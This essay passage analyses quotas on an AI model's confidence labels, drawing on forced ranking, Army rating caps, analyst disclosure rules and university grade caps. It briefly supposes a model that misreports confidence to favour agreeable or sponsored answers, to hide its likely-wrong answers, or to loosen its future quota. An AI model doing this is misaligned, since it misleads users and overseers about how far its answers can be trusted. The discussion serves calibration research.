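| | No budget | At most 20 "strong" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preferences reported truthfully | 7.0% | 85.7% |
| Strong preferences reported truthfully | 97.2% | 84.9% |
| "Strong" reports that were true | 51% | 86% |
| AUROC of the reports | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Efficiency | 52.4% | 87.2% |

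The third and fourth rows follow from the first two if strong and weak preferences were equally common. Efficiency is 50% when everyone always reports "strong" and 100% when everyone is honest.

Without a budget, about 95% of reports were "strong", and a "strong" report was barely more informative than a coin flip. These reporters closely resemble a model that labels nearly everything "high". The budget made the reports informative and achieved about three quarters of the possible gain in efficiency.

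The remaining errors came partly from participants having to ration their "strong" reports one round at a time. Some ran out before the end. Others had many strong preferences early on and began saving their reports for later. Efficiency was 91.2% in the first ten rounds, higher than the average for the whole experiment. A model that labels answers one by one with a running count could make the same mistakes, which is a reason to show it the whole batch first.

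Engelmann and Grimm also tried several ways of encouraging honesty without a budget. When participants kept the same partner for all 40 rounds, they reported 11.6% of weak preferences truthfully. When the experiment revealed each person's true preference after every round, the figure was only 5.6%. Some participants apparently reacted to a single exaggeration by reporting "strong" from then on. Letting people choose their partners worked best, at 30.9%, still far below the 85.7% under a budget.

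The budget had a very large effect, but the experiment was small. The 24 people in each condition formed three separate groups of eight, so the statistical test could not have given a p-value below 0.10, whatever the results. The conditions were also ideal for a quota, because participants knew exactly how strong their preferences were and the budget matched the true odds. A language model and its designer may not have these advantages.

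Engelmann and Grimm describe other experiments with similar results. In one, voters could save votes for later decisions, and the outcomes were nearly as efficient as theory predicted even though the best strategy was hard to calculate. In another, voters divided a supply of votes among several issues. They departed from the predicted strategy more often when there were more than two issues, but efficiency stayed close to the prediction.

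### Favouring particular answers does not cancel

A quota removes the incentive to exaggerate only if the reporter values a high label equally on every answer. It might instead want to oversell particular answers, such as those that agree with the user or recommend a sponsor's product. Let kᵢ be the taste for a high label on answer i. The reporter's net reward from that answer is

kᵢp − c(p − bᵢ)² = p(kᵢ + 2cbᵢ) − cp² − cbᵢ²

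The quota fixes the total of cp² over the batch, and the labels can't change the total of cbᵢ². That leaves only the first term, which is largest when the reporter ranks its answers by

bᵢ + kᵢ / (2c)

If kᵢ is the same for every answer, this order matches the order of the reporter's beliefs. If kᵢ varies, the reporter treats each favoured answer as more likely to be right than it is.

Suppose the reporter in the running example favours only its ten weakest answers, with kᵢ equal to c. Each has a belief of 0.5 but ranks as if it had a belief of 1.0. Without a quota, the reporter labels these ten answers "high" and the other 90 honestly. Under the 60/30/10 quota, the ten answers still get "high" labels, but to make room, ten answers with a belief of 0.9 drop to "medium" and ten with a belief of 0.7 drop to "low".

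A reporter that wants to hide its mistakes is a more extreme case, because it gains most from high labels on answers that are probably wrong. If the taste kᵢ falls by more than 2c per unit of belief, the reporter completely reverses the order of its labels under the quota, giving the highest ones to the answers it believes in least.

| What the reporter wants, besides accuracy | Brier score, no quota | Brier score, 60/30/10 quota | ECE, no quota | ECE, 60/30/10 quota |
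|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0 | 0 |
| High labels on all answers equally | 0.170 | 0.142 | 0.10 | 0 |
| High labels on its ten weakest answers | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| High labels on answers likely to be wrong | 0.170 | 0.198 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The quota matches the true mix exactly in every row, yet it makes the labels worse in the last two. The quota limits the number of high labels, so a reporter that misleads about particular answers must mislead about others too. Before using a quota, a designer should therefore test whether a model's overconfidence is general or depends on the answer's content.

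A quota can still correct mild favouritism. If k is the strength of the reporter's preference for high labels on the ten weakest answers, the reporter labels them honestly when c is more than 2.5 times k under the 60/30/10 quota, compared with more than five times k without it. This is because the reporter must now rank a favoured answer above better ones to give it a higher label, instead of just moving it past a cut-off.

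Ball and Kattwinkel give the general condition for a quota to work, which mathematicians call cyclical monotonicity. The condition fails if the reporter would gain overall by moving honest labels around a circle of answers, so that each answer gets the next one's label. In that case a quota can't make the reporter label honestly, even in a very large batch. The same condition determines whether fees on labels could make the reporter honest one answer at a time, so replacing the quota with fees wouldn't help in the last two rows of the table. A larger reward for accuracy would help, because it changes what the reporter gains by moving the labels.

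### How many labels will be wrong?

Even when a general taste for high labels cancels, some labels will be wrong because no real batch matches the quota exactly. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate a limit on the average number of errors when the quota equals the true long-run shares. For m labels and K independent answers,

expected share of wrong labels ≤ (m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K)

With 200 cases and three options, at most 10% of decisions on average differ from what an honest reporter would have chosen without a quota. An honest "high" label on an answer that turns out to be false doesn't count toward that 10%.

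The limit falls slowly as the batch grows, and reducing it from 10% to 5% takes four times as many answers. It rises quickly with the number of labels. A limit of 10% requires 1,600 answers for five labels and about 18,000 for ten. For a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, it would require 25 million. This strongly favours using few labels. A reporter can still privately distinguish hundreds of levels of confidence without raising the limit.

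The typical error can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose the running example's 60/30/10 mix is only a long-run average, and each batch of 100 answers is a random sample. The formula allows up to 14% of labels to be wrong, but a reporter that orders its answers perfectly mislabels only about 6% of them. Wrong labels are usually one step from the honest ones.

If the quota is wrong, larger batches remove the errors due to chance but not those caused by the mismatch, as in the earlier opioid example. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that, except in trivial cases, no way of linking decisions can achieve the intended result for every possible mix, even within a narrow range.

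### A chain of false labels

Ball and Kattwinkel's limits apply to the number of wrong labels, regardless of how wrong each one is. This matters most in the "cascade of lies" described earlier. Suppose a reporter has five answers, with beliefs of 50%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and must use each of the labels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% once.

| Belief | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | False labels | Total squared error |
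|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of small changes | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 4 | 0.04 |
| One large change | 50% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 1 | 0.16 |

One false label would be enough to meet the quota, but a reporter rewarded under the Brier score prefers four.

The chain is also better for users, as in the 40/30/30 example, but an auditor who counts false labels would find that four of the five are false and might conclude that the reporter is dishonest. The quota caused all four and also made the reporter overconfident, since its labels average 70% and its beliefs only 62%. A reporter that generally prefers high labels would give the same five labels as one that doesn't, so labels given under a quota don't show whether a reporter would exaggerate without one.

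### Who sets the shares?

If the designer doesn't know the right shares, estimating them from the reporter's own labels brings back the original problem. Engelmann and Grimm point out that people have an incentive to lie about how often they care strongly, because claiming to care about almost everything could get them a looser budget. Similarly, if a model labels 95% of its answers "high" in a trial and the designer copies those shares, the quota will permit the same bunching.

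Rewarding accuracy more heavily during the trial may not be enough. In the running example, suppose c is ten times k in the trial but only equal to k afterwards. Raising one answer from "medium" to "high" in the trial leaves the reporter 0.2k worse off overall. But if the designer copies the trial shares, every later batch will allow one extra "high" label, which leaves the reporter 0.16k better off each time. After two batches, the gains exceed the original loss. This incentive would affect a model only if it were trained or prompted across both stages, but a designer who repeatedly updates a quota from a model's latest labels could create that situation by accident.

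Checking which answers are right is safer, provided that the designer chooses the questions. However, overall accuracy determines only what the average label should be. An accuracy of 80% fits quotas of both 60/30/10 and 50/50/0, and to choose between them, the designer must sort answers into more and less reliable groups. If the designer sorts them by the model's own labels, the model can still influence the quota. An outside measure of difficulty, such as how often other models get each question right, would avoid this, though it might miss differences that only the model can detect.

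A reporter with a strong preference for high labels will always choose the top of a range, so a range of 40% to 80% "high" works like a fixed quota of 80% for that reporter. The laboratory budget was also a range, since participants could report "strong" anywhere from zero to 20 times, and almost all of them used all 20. A range is still useful when the right share is uncertain and the reporter is honest, because it leaves the reporter free to choose the share.

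### When the reporter is already honest

If the reporter already wants what the designer wants, it would choose honest labels without a quota, and a quota can only interfere with that. The same is true if the reporter's preference for high labels is too weak to change any label, which in the running example means that k is below 0.2c. The designer therefore needs to know whether the preference is strong enough to change labels.

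How much a quota worsens an honest reporter's Brier score depends on how well it matches the long-run shares. If it matches them and batches of 100 answers vary only by chance, it worsens the score by about 0.0025. The same quota improves the score by about 0.0255 for a reporter that would otherwise label everything "high". On these figures, a designer should use the quota if there is more than about a 9% chance of having such a reporter.

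A quota that fits badly is much harder to justify. In the earlier example, the 40/30/30 quota worsened an honest reporter's score by 0.016 and improved an exaggerating reporter's by only 0.012, so the designer would need to be at least 57% sure that the reporter exaggerates. Both thresholds assume that the reporter can rank its answers perfectly and that any bias toward high labels is the same for every answer.

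## What happened when employers, armies and regulators constrained the distribution of ratings?

Forced ranking, also called forced distribution or stack ranking, is a quota system in which managers must place a set share of their staff in each rating category. Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, made the practice famous with a split of 20% top performers, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. The US Army limits how many of its officers can get top ratings, and US regulators have made stockbrokers publish how often they rate stocks "buy".

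A quota on people's ratings can change how informative the ratings are. It can also change how people work, because they know that only some of them can get a high rating. Only the first effect carries over to confidence labels, because answers have no effort or morale to change. Most of the workplace research measured effort and morale.

### Lenient and compressed ratings

Employers adopted forced ranking to correct two faults in managers' ratings. *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2023) describes these as leniency, when average ratings exceed average performance, and compression, when ratings vary less than performance does.

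OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), a proposal from the US government's personnel office, covers civil servants below the senior ranks who were rated on a five-level scale. In 2024, 42.7% of them received the top rating and 21.7% the second. From 2022 to 2024, only 0.5% received a rating below "Fully Successful". This pattern closely resembles that of a language model that labels nearly everything "high".

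OPM argues that a properly working system would not give close to half of employees the highest rating. But the shape of a distribution can't show that by itself, any more than it can for a model's labels. Kusterer and Sliwka's model of a rational supervisor explains how compressed ratings can be honest. The supervisor sees n noisy signals of a worker's performance, such as n pieces of work. Let m be the average performance of all workers, s the average of the signals, A the variance of performance across workers and E the variance of the noise in one signal. The supervisor's best estimate is

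m + w(s − m), where w = nA / (nA + E)

If A and E are equal, w is 0.5 with one signal and 0.8 with four. A worker whose signals average 20 points above the norm should then get a rating 10 points above it with one signal and 16 points above it with four. Narrow ratings may only mean that the supervisor has seen very little, and a rule that makes that supervisor spread them out adds no information.

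In the same model, a supervisor who cares about the worker adds a constant to this estimate:

leniency = (concern for the worker × worker's gain per rating point) / weight on accuracy

This supervisor corresponds to the reporter in the previous section who generally prefers high labels. A reader who knows the constant amount the supervisor adds to each rating can subtract it without losing information. Leniency does harm when it varies between supervisors in ways the reader can't predict.

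Kusterer and Sliwka tested the model online with 780 people. Workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, and supervisors saw a random sample of each worker's results and estimated the percentage the worker had got right. This kind of rating is closer to a confidence label than most performance ratings are, because it can be checked against the truth. When the rating set the worker's bonus, supervisors gave higher ratings for the same sample of results, and the ratings predicted true performance less well. Paying supervisors for accuracy reduced the leniency. Showing them more of the work made the ratings more varied and more informative.

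Supervisors who were more generous in separate money-sharing games rated no more leniently than others, contrary to one prediction. They spent longer on their ratings, which were more accurate on average.

The workers had finished before anyone rated them, and the comparison holds the observed results fixed, so the extra leniency came from the supervisors, not the work. This makes the finding relevant to models. The experiment supports the diagnosis behind forced ranking, that supervisors rate too leniently, but it included no quota. The remedies it tested were better information and rewards for accuracy.

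### Effects on effort

*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) describes the main experiment on forced distributions, which measured workers' output. Supervisors rated individual workers, whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to vary them. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more under the forced distribution.

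The gain was less clear when participants had already worked under unrestricted ratings. The forced distribution did harm when workers could easily sabotage one another. It makes each worker's rating depend on the ratings of others, which gives workers a reason to interfere with one another.

OPM cites an earlier version of this experiment as evidence that fixed distributions counter leniency. That is true almost by definition, since requiring some low ratings lowers the average whether or not the right people get them. Higher output doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate either. *Public comment* (Menchaca, 2026), a response to OPM's proposal by the Niskanen Center, a policy institute, points out that the experimenters also warned against imposing a forced distribution on people used to a more "liberal" system. Federal employees fit that description well.

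Few other experiments have tested this. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) knew of only this experiment that had compared a forced distribution with differences in ratings that supervisors chose freely. *The hidden cost of firing your lowest performers* (Miller, 2026) reports a newer two-part experiment on "rank and yank", the practice of dismissing the people ranked lowest. The practice raised productivity in the short term, but those who remained became less trusting, less cooperative and more willing to undercut each other.

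Answers to a question can't do any of this. They can't try harder because the top label is scarce, and one answer can't sabotage another. The closest equivalent is the model described earlier that spoils a good answer to fit a low label, but that damage comes from the model assigning the label rather than from the answer being rated.

Researchers have mostly used simulations of forced ranking to study a different benefit, the gradual replacement of weak staff. In the best-known one, from 2005, Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated a workforce's potential over 30 years. *A new hope for rank and yank* later modified the rule and found that a probationary period before dismissal might preserve some of the gains while seeming fairer.

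These gains come from changing who is in the workforce. A developer could do something similar by discarding the answers with the lowest labels, but the remaining answers would be better only if worse answers already tended to get lower labels. Simulations of dismissal assume a level of skill at telling good workers from bad ones, so they can't show that a quota improves managers' judgment.

### Quotas on small groups

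In *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation*, McEntire (2025) simulated companies that rank people within teams and, for example, dismiss the bottom 15% and promote the top 15%. In the simulations, the rule systematically misclassified people, however well the company applied it.

Suppose a fifth of a large company's staff deserve the top rating, teams of ten are formed at random, and each team must give exactly two top ratings. Some teams will have three or four people who deserve one, and others will have one or none. Even if every manager judges perfectly, about 24% of the deserving people will miss the top rating, and an equal number of others will get it instead. In groups of 50 with ten top ratings each, the figure falls to about 11%.

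These errors come from the quota rather than from how people react to it, so a quota would produce them in a batch of answers just as much as in a team, even though answers can't react.

### Relative and absolute ratings

Green and Rahmani (2021) divide rating formats into absolute and relative. Absolute formats, such as checklists and graphic scales, compare a worker with an objective standard. Relative formats, such as rankings, paired comparisons and forced distributions, compare workers with one another. A relative format removes differences in leniency between supervisors, because a lenient supervisor can't rank everyone first. It also removes real differences between groups, because a strong team and a weak one get the same ratings.

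A simple model can weigh these two effects. Let G be the variance of performance between groups, D the variance within them, and V the variance of leniency between supervisors. Assume that leniency is unrelated to performance, that supervisors otherwise judge perfectly, and that a relative rating shows how far each person is from the group's average. The squared correlation between ratings and true performance is then

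- absolute format: (G + D) / (G + D + V)
- relative format: D / (G + D)

The relative format is more informative when

V > G(1 + G/D)

If a fifth of the variation in performance lies between groups (G = 0.2, D = 0.8), the relative format does better once V exceeds 0.25. If the groups are all equally good, it does better whenever leniency differs at all. If one supervisor rates everyone with the same leniency, V is zero and the relative format can only lose information.

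For a language model, the groups are batches of questions, and V is the variance of its overconfidence from one batch to the next. One of the assumptions fails here because overconfidence is related to performance. Models' labels barely fall when questions get harder, so they are most overconfident on the batches where they do worst. In the extreme case, a model's average label is the same on every batch, so its labels contain no information about which batches are harder for a quota to destroy. The loss from a quota on each batch would be larger for a better-calibrated model, whose confidence does fall on hard questions.

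Reviews of actual workplaces haven't settled whether forced distributions do more good than harm. OPM describes a review by Wijayanti and colleagues of 41 articles published between 1960 and 2022, in which several studies indicated that forced distributions can improve accuracy by eliminating leniency. Menchaca replies that the review discusses at length how mixed the findings are, and that it considers the risks greater than the benefits where people's jobs depend on one another. That risk concerns cooperation between employees, so it doesn't apply to labels on answers. The finding about leniency is relevant to labels, but eliminating leniency corrects the average rating without necessarily improving the ranking.

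### Calibration committees

Some employers use calibration committees instead of fixing the share of employees who receive each rating. A committee is a group of supervisors who assign ratings or revise those that an employee's direct supervisor proposed. "Calibration" here means bringing ratings to a common standard, which is looser than the statistical meaning.

Kusterer and Sliwka summarise three studies of committees that review supervisors' ratings. One, by Demeré and colleagues (2019), used data from a large multinational company and found that the committees tended to reduce leniency. Another, by Grabner and colleagues (2020), found signs that committees discipline supervisors. Supervisors who inflated ratings received worse evaluations themselves, and those who spread their ratings more widely were more likely to be promoted.

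The third study, a laboratory experiment by Ockenfels and colleagues (2020), comes closest to isolating the source of the benefit. It compared a single supervisor who saw one signal of performance with a single supervisor who saw several, and with a group whose members each saw a separate signal. Ratings were less compressed in both conditions with more signals. Extra information can therefore widen the spread of ratings without a committee or a quota.

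The discipline Grabner and colleagues describe acts on supervisors, and the extra signals improve what supervisors know, so neither requires employees to change. Employees can still respond to a committee, for instance by making their work visible to managers other than their own. Developers could copy both parts by rewarding a model for accurate labels and giving it more evidence about each answer, such as several independent attempts at the question. Kusterer and Sliwka add that committees may be less useful where ratings have no material consequences, because there is less leniency to correct.

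### The return of forced ranking

*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had abandoned relative rankings by the mid-2010s, while Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened them since 2022. Yildirim's theory suggests that no single policy is best. Under this theory, employers who want to motivate staff through confidential ratings should compare people with their peers when individual output is a good sign of talent, and reward the team when it is a noisy one. The theory concerns effort, so it gives no guidance on labelling answers.

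The largest recent change is in the US government. About 96% of senior executives received one of the top two ratings in 2023, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2025), and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lifted the ban on forced distributions for that group. The ban for most other staff ended on August 6, 2026. Kupor (2026) announced in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate* that OPM could now require and enforce a standard distribution.

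An OPM manual gave an example distribution with 10% of staff at the top rating level and 20% at the next. FedManager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle* reports that the example allowed ranges of 5% to 15% and 15% to 25% for these levels, with variations by occupation, location and part of the agency. It also reports that agencies had to set up calibration programmes by September 20.

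The limit for the current year turned out looser, at 40%. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) quotes OPM calling it "a ceiling, not a target". In 2024, 64.4% of staff on the five-level scale received one of the top two ratings. If the cap covers both levels, nearly four in ten of those staff would have to be rated lower. Managers who gave high ratings to two thirds of their staff will probably treat the cap as a target anyway, as participants in Engelmann and Grimm's experiment did with their budget.

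An early report, *'A rushed and complicated system.' Federal employees say they're in the dark* (Heckman, 2026), says that managers are "playing a numbers game" and that the rule's limit risks setting teammates against each other. *'It's The Price is Right'* (Wagner, 2026) reports that a whistleblower alleges US Citizenship and Immigration Services forced its 2025 ratings into a fixed distribution months before this became legal.

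People may also change how they work in response to their ratings. A division of the IRS warned staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if their ratings fell, according to Heckman's *IRS says it needs top performers* (2026). If a low rating causes employees to do less, it becomes more accurate as a result. A low confidence label doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change the quality of the answer.

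None of these reports measures whether the new ratings identify good work better than the old ones. Menchaca had asked OPM to test this first, with randomised pilots and independent evaluation. The old ratings were bunched closely enough that a quota could help, if managers know more about their staff's performance than they have been willing to report. Without a pilot, it will be hard to tell whether the ratings have become more accurate or just lower.

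### Military caps and the timing of top ratings

The US Army limits how many above-average evaluations superiors can give their officers. The limit is cumulative, so each top rating uses up part of a superior's allowance. Officers call keeping track of this allowance "managing a profile".

A running allowance gives raters a reason to consider when a top rating will most help an officer, as well as who has earned it. Suppose a superior rates the same four officers every year and can give two top ratings a year. Two are up for promotion this year and the other two next year. To help them all, the superior can give the top ratings each year to the pair up for promotion. Over two years each officer gets one top rating and one ordinary one, and the superior meets the cap exactly. The ratings then depend on when each officer was up for promotion, not on performance.

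Taking turns has the same result wherever a rater wants to be fair to a group or avoid arguments within it. Anyone who checked only the share of each label would think the system was working perfectly. The timing problem comes from the rater's freedom to choose who gets the scarce label. It doesn't depend on how officers respond to the cap, for example by seeking a post with weaker competition.

A language model could produce a similar pattern without any motive to protect officers. If it must label one answer in five "high" and keeps a running count, it might give the label to every fifth answer. It would then meet the quota exactly, but its AUROC would be about 0.5.

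### Stock analysts after 2002

Stock recommendations are the closest of these cases to confidence labels, because they can be checked against later returns. Analysts at brokers and investment banks rate shares as "buy", "hold" or "sell". Many of the banks wanted business from the companies their analysts covered, which created a motive for optimistic ratings. Negative ratings made up only about 4.5% of the recommendations in one large database.

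New rules in 2002 required brokerage firms to publish the percentage of their stock ratings in each category. The rules set no quota, so a firm could still rate 90% of the stocks it covered "buy" if it disclosed this. They came at the same time as limits on investment bankers' influence over research and the Global Settlement, an agreement between regulators and the largest banks. Any later change in the ratings could have come from several of these measures.

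Ratings became less optimistic, but the disclosure rules can explain at most part of the change. Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006) found that the share of "buy" ratings had been falling since mid-2000, about two years before the rules.

The same four researchers used 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms on more than 12,000 companies to compare brokers who gave different shares of "buy" ratings (University of Michigan, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*). "Buy" recommendations from the brokers who used the label least outperformed those from the brokers who used it most by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. But downgrades to "hold" or "sell" did better by 0.46 points when they came from the most optimistic brokers.

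The brokers chose their own mix of ratings, but the reversal suggests that the sparing ones were not simply better analysts, because their downgrades should then have been better too. A more natural explanation is that a label is more informative when the broker seldom uses it. This gives some support to quotas that make "high" scarce, but it also suggests the simpler alternative of telling readers how often a reporter uses each label, so that they can allow for it.

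Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that recommendations as a whole became less informative after the rules. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more frequent and less informative. Many brokers had also switched from five rating levels to three, which alone could have reduced the information. An earlier version of the study concluded that the rules had partly achieved their aim of curbing conflicts of interest, which suggests that labels can become less informative even as they become less biased.

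Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes later research that found analysts' top picks had improved for institutional investors but not for ordinary ones.

Unlike an employee who works harder for a bonus, a company can't improve its returns by trying to earn a "buy" rating. But it can pressure the analyst, and investors who act on a recommendation move the share price, which researchers also use to judge the recommendation. An answer can't pressure the model that labels it, and the label doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so the same change in labels would be easier to assess in a model.

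The running example can reproduce the pattern that Kadan and colleagues found. Suppose a reporter has only two labels. It gives "high" to the 60 answers with a 0.9 chance of being right and the 30 with a 0.7 chance, and "low" to the ten weakest. A cap then allows only 40 "high" labels, and the reporter keeps them for 40 of its best answers.

| | Accuracy under "high" | Accuracy under "low" | Resolution |
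|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (90 "high", 10 "low") | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Cap of 40 (40 "high", 60 "low") | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The cap makes "high" more trustworthy, but 20 of the best answers are now labeled "low" along with the 10 worst, and the labels are less informative overall. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the top label would think the cap had worked.

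## What happened when schools and universities fixed the distribution of grades?

Grades bunch at the top of the scale much as confidence labels do, and universities have tried to correct this with similar rules. In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A grades to 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four students. The limit starts in fall 2027, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Princeton and Wellesley adopted looser limits in 2004 and later dropped them. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to fix schools' grade distributions.

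It is easy to check whether a rule that fixes the distribution of grades changes them, but much harder to find out whether the new grades measure the quality of the work better. Students can also change how they study or which courses they take, which complicates the comparison.

### Harvard's cap on A's

A's made up 24% of Harvard College's grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025 (Claybaugh, 2025, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*). By 2025, a student needed a grade point average (GPA) of 3.989 out of 4 for the highest honours. *A proposal for updating grading policies* (Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, 2026), which set out the cap, argues that the small differences left between top students reflect random noise more than performance.

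A quota can only help if graders know more than their grades show, and at Harvard they probably do. Instructors typically calculate a numerical score for each student and then convert it to a letter. When Claybaugh's office surveyed faculty members, about half said they could not give the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. They worried about losing students to easier courses and about poor ratings from the students who stayed.

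The subcommittee thought that urging restraint would fail in the long run, because the first instructors to grade strictly would lose enrolments. In the short run, however, the share of A's at Harvard fell from 60% to 53% in one semester after the college asked instructors to curb grade inflation (Cipriano, 2026, *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*). Later comparisons of grades before and after the cap will have to allow for this earlier fall.

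The cap leaves A-minuses unlimited, so grades could bunch one step lower. The chance that two grades picked at random differ is a rough measure of how finely grades distinguish students. The table starts from the subcommittee's figures of about two thirds A's, and nearly 85% A's and A-minuses combined. It treats everything below A-minus as one grade and assumes that every A the cap removes becomes an A-minus.

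| | A | A-minus | Lower | Chance that two grades differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 67% | 18% | 15% | 50% |
| A's fall to 32% | 32% | 53% | 15% | 59% |
| A's fall to 20% | 20% | 65% | 15% | 52% |

The middle row is close to what Harvard expects once the four extra A's per course are included. A flat 20% limit on A's would mostly move the crowding to another grade, unless instructors also gave more B's. The limit would still help a reader who only wanted to identify the very best students.

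Harvard's faculty also voted to use an average percentile rank, instead of GPA, for honours and prizes. If n students take a course and r is a student's position counting up from the bottom, the percentile rank is

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

with tied students sharing their average position. In a course of 100 with 20 A's and 80 A-minuses, an A-minus puts a student at about the 40th percentile. With 70 A's and 30 A-minuses, it would be about the 15th. The proposal encourages instructors to submit their raw scores too, which would separate students who have the same letter. But the ranks won't appear on transcripts, so employers and graduate schools will see only the letters.

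### The four extra A's

A flat 20% limit would allow one A in a class of five. The four extra A's allow all five students to get one, and raise the limit to six in a class of ten and 24 in a class of 100. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading justified the extra A's by saying that a flat limit might leave a very small class with few or none, and that small courses often attract advanced and highly motivated students.

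The first reason is the small-batch problem that also affects confidence labels. If each student has a 20% chance of belonging to the top fifth of all students, a class of N has 0.2N such students on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4√N. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (Schwartz, 2026) proposed an allowance of 0.2N + 0.6√N, rounded up, so that a class would have enough A's for its top students about 95% of the time. The faculty kept the simpler rule. The table gives the number of A's allowed and, in brackets, the chance that a randomly formed class contains more top students than that.

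| Class size | Flat 20% | 20% plus four | Schwartz's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 (32%) | 6 (0.1%) | 4 (3%) |
| 100 | 20 (44%) | 24 (13%) | 26 (6%) |

Four extra A's are far more than a class of ten needs to allow for chance, and slightly fewer than a class of 100 needs. The two formulas give the same result at about 44 students. By Schwartz's figures, A's made up 77% of grades in classes of up to 12 students in 2024–25 and could still make up 71% under the cap, while the share in larger classes would have to fall from 61% to 27%. The cap therefore barely restricts small advanced classes, which Schwartz says graduate schools look at most closely.

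The second reason is that real classes aren't random samples. The Harvard Crimson's editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects to applying one distribution to courses such as Mathematics 55, which students enter only with substantial preparation. Schwartz replies that all students take advanced courses in their own field, so an A in those courses should mark the best advanced work.

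They disagree about whom graders should compare a student with when giving an A. If an A means "top fifth of this class", nobody can tell from the grade how good the class was. A relative confidence label has the same limitation.

### Early adjustments

Claybaugh has asked instructors to treat the cap as an "absolute maximum" from fall 2026, a year early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) describes how some are preparing. The newspaper's analysis of grading data suggests the cap will affect smaller arts and humanities courses unevenly.

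Theatre, Dance and Media gave A's to 91% of its undergraduates last year. Peter Simpson, who teaches movement-based acting there, now gives more weight to weekly writing assignments, attendance and punctuality. Lower marks for these are easier to justify than lower marks for creativity. But Simpson doesn't know how to grade a student who excels at performance and struggles with the more measurable tasks.

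The new rubric will probably spread the grades out, partly by measuring something other than acting. A language model could similarly meet a quota by giving low confidence labels to long answers or answers on unusual topics, whether or not those answers were more often wrong.

Other courses may stop giving letter grades. Federico Cortese, who conducts the Harvard Radcliffe Orchestra, would accept grades of "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" if all performance courses did the same. Using these grades is the only way to opt out of the cap, and courses that do so don't count towards the percentile rank. Readers of a transcript would then learn even less about a student's performance in these courses than they do from an inflated A.

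A third response could make grades more informative. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) describes a new set of exams for a course on happiness. Written exams on the main ideas determine whether a student's grade falls in the A range, and any hard-working, talented student can do well on them. Difficult multiple-choice exams then determine whether the grade is an A or an A-minus.

If the hard questions test deeper understanding, Rinard can distinguish students who would have tied on an easier exam. The quota then leads the grader both to collect new evidence and to report more of what she already knows. The design also keeps the written exams non-competitive, so students lose nothing on them by studying together.

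These preparations can't show whether the cap works. Harvard will review the policy after three years, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*. A lower share of A's would only show that instructors had complied. A better test would be whether an A predicted a student's results in later courses more accurately than before the cap.

### Princeton's 35% guideline

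Princeton's policy of April 2004 was less strict than Harvard's. Eisgruber (2013) describes it in *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment* as a recommendation that each department, over time, give A-range grades (A-plus, A and A-minus) to no more than 35% of course work and 55% of independent work by juniors and seniors. A single course could exceed 35% if others in the department balanced it.

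The share of A's at Princeton rose from 30% in 1974 to 48% in 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*. Princeton University (2006) reported that the share fell from 47.0% in the two years before the policy to 41.0% in the first two years under it. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that it then stayed above the target, at 40.1% in 2008–11 and 41.8% in 2010–13.

Even this fall may not be entirely due to the policy. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) summarises a review which found that grades began to fall a year before the policy, largely because faculty had become more aware of the problem. The recent fall at Harvard also came before any cap.

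Princeton's faculty removed the numerical grading target in October 2014. The reviewers said that people too often mistook it for a quota and that it made students feel they were competing for scarce A's. They found no measurable harm to graduates' chances of jobs or further study. Readers of Princeton transcripts may have adjusted for the stricter grading, much as a recalibration map adjusts for a model's overconfidence.

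None of these reasons concerned whether an A had become a better indicator of the quality of a student's work, and the review's published findings don't measure that. The closest thing to evidence is the opinion of people who taught there. Fred Hughson, a molecular biologist, told Cipriano that the old policy had helped outstanding students send "a very clear signal" that is now much harder to send.

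By 2024–25, 66.7% of course grades were in the A range, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. Clarence Rowley, who chaired the 2014 review, now thinks it may have been too optimistic to leave the matter to departments. The rise suggests that the target had held grades down, but grades also rose steeply over the same years at Harvard, which had no such target.

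### Wellesley's cap on the average

Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, limited the average grade instead of the number of A's. From fall 2004, introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students were to average no higher than 3.33, a B-plus. Instructors could exceed this limit if they explained in writing why a class was unusually good.

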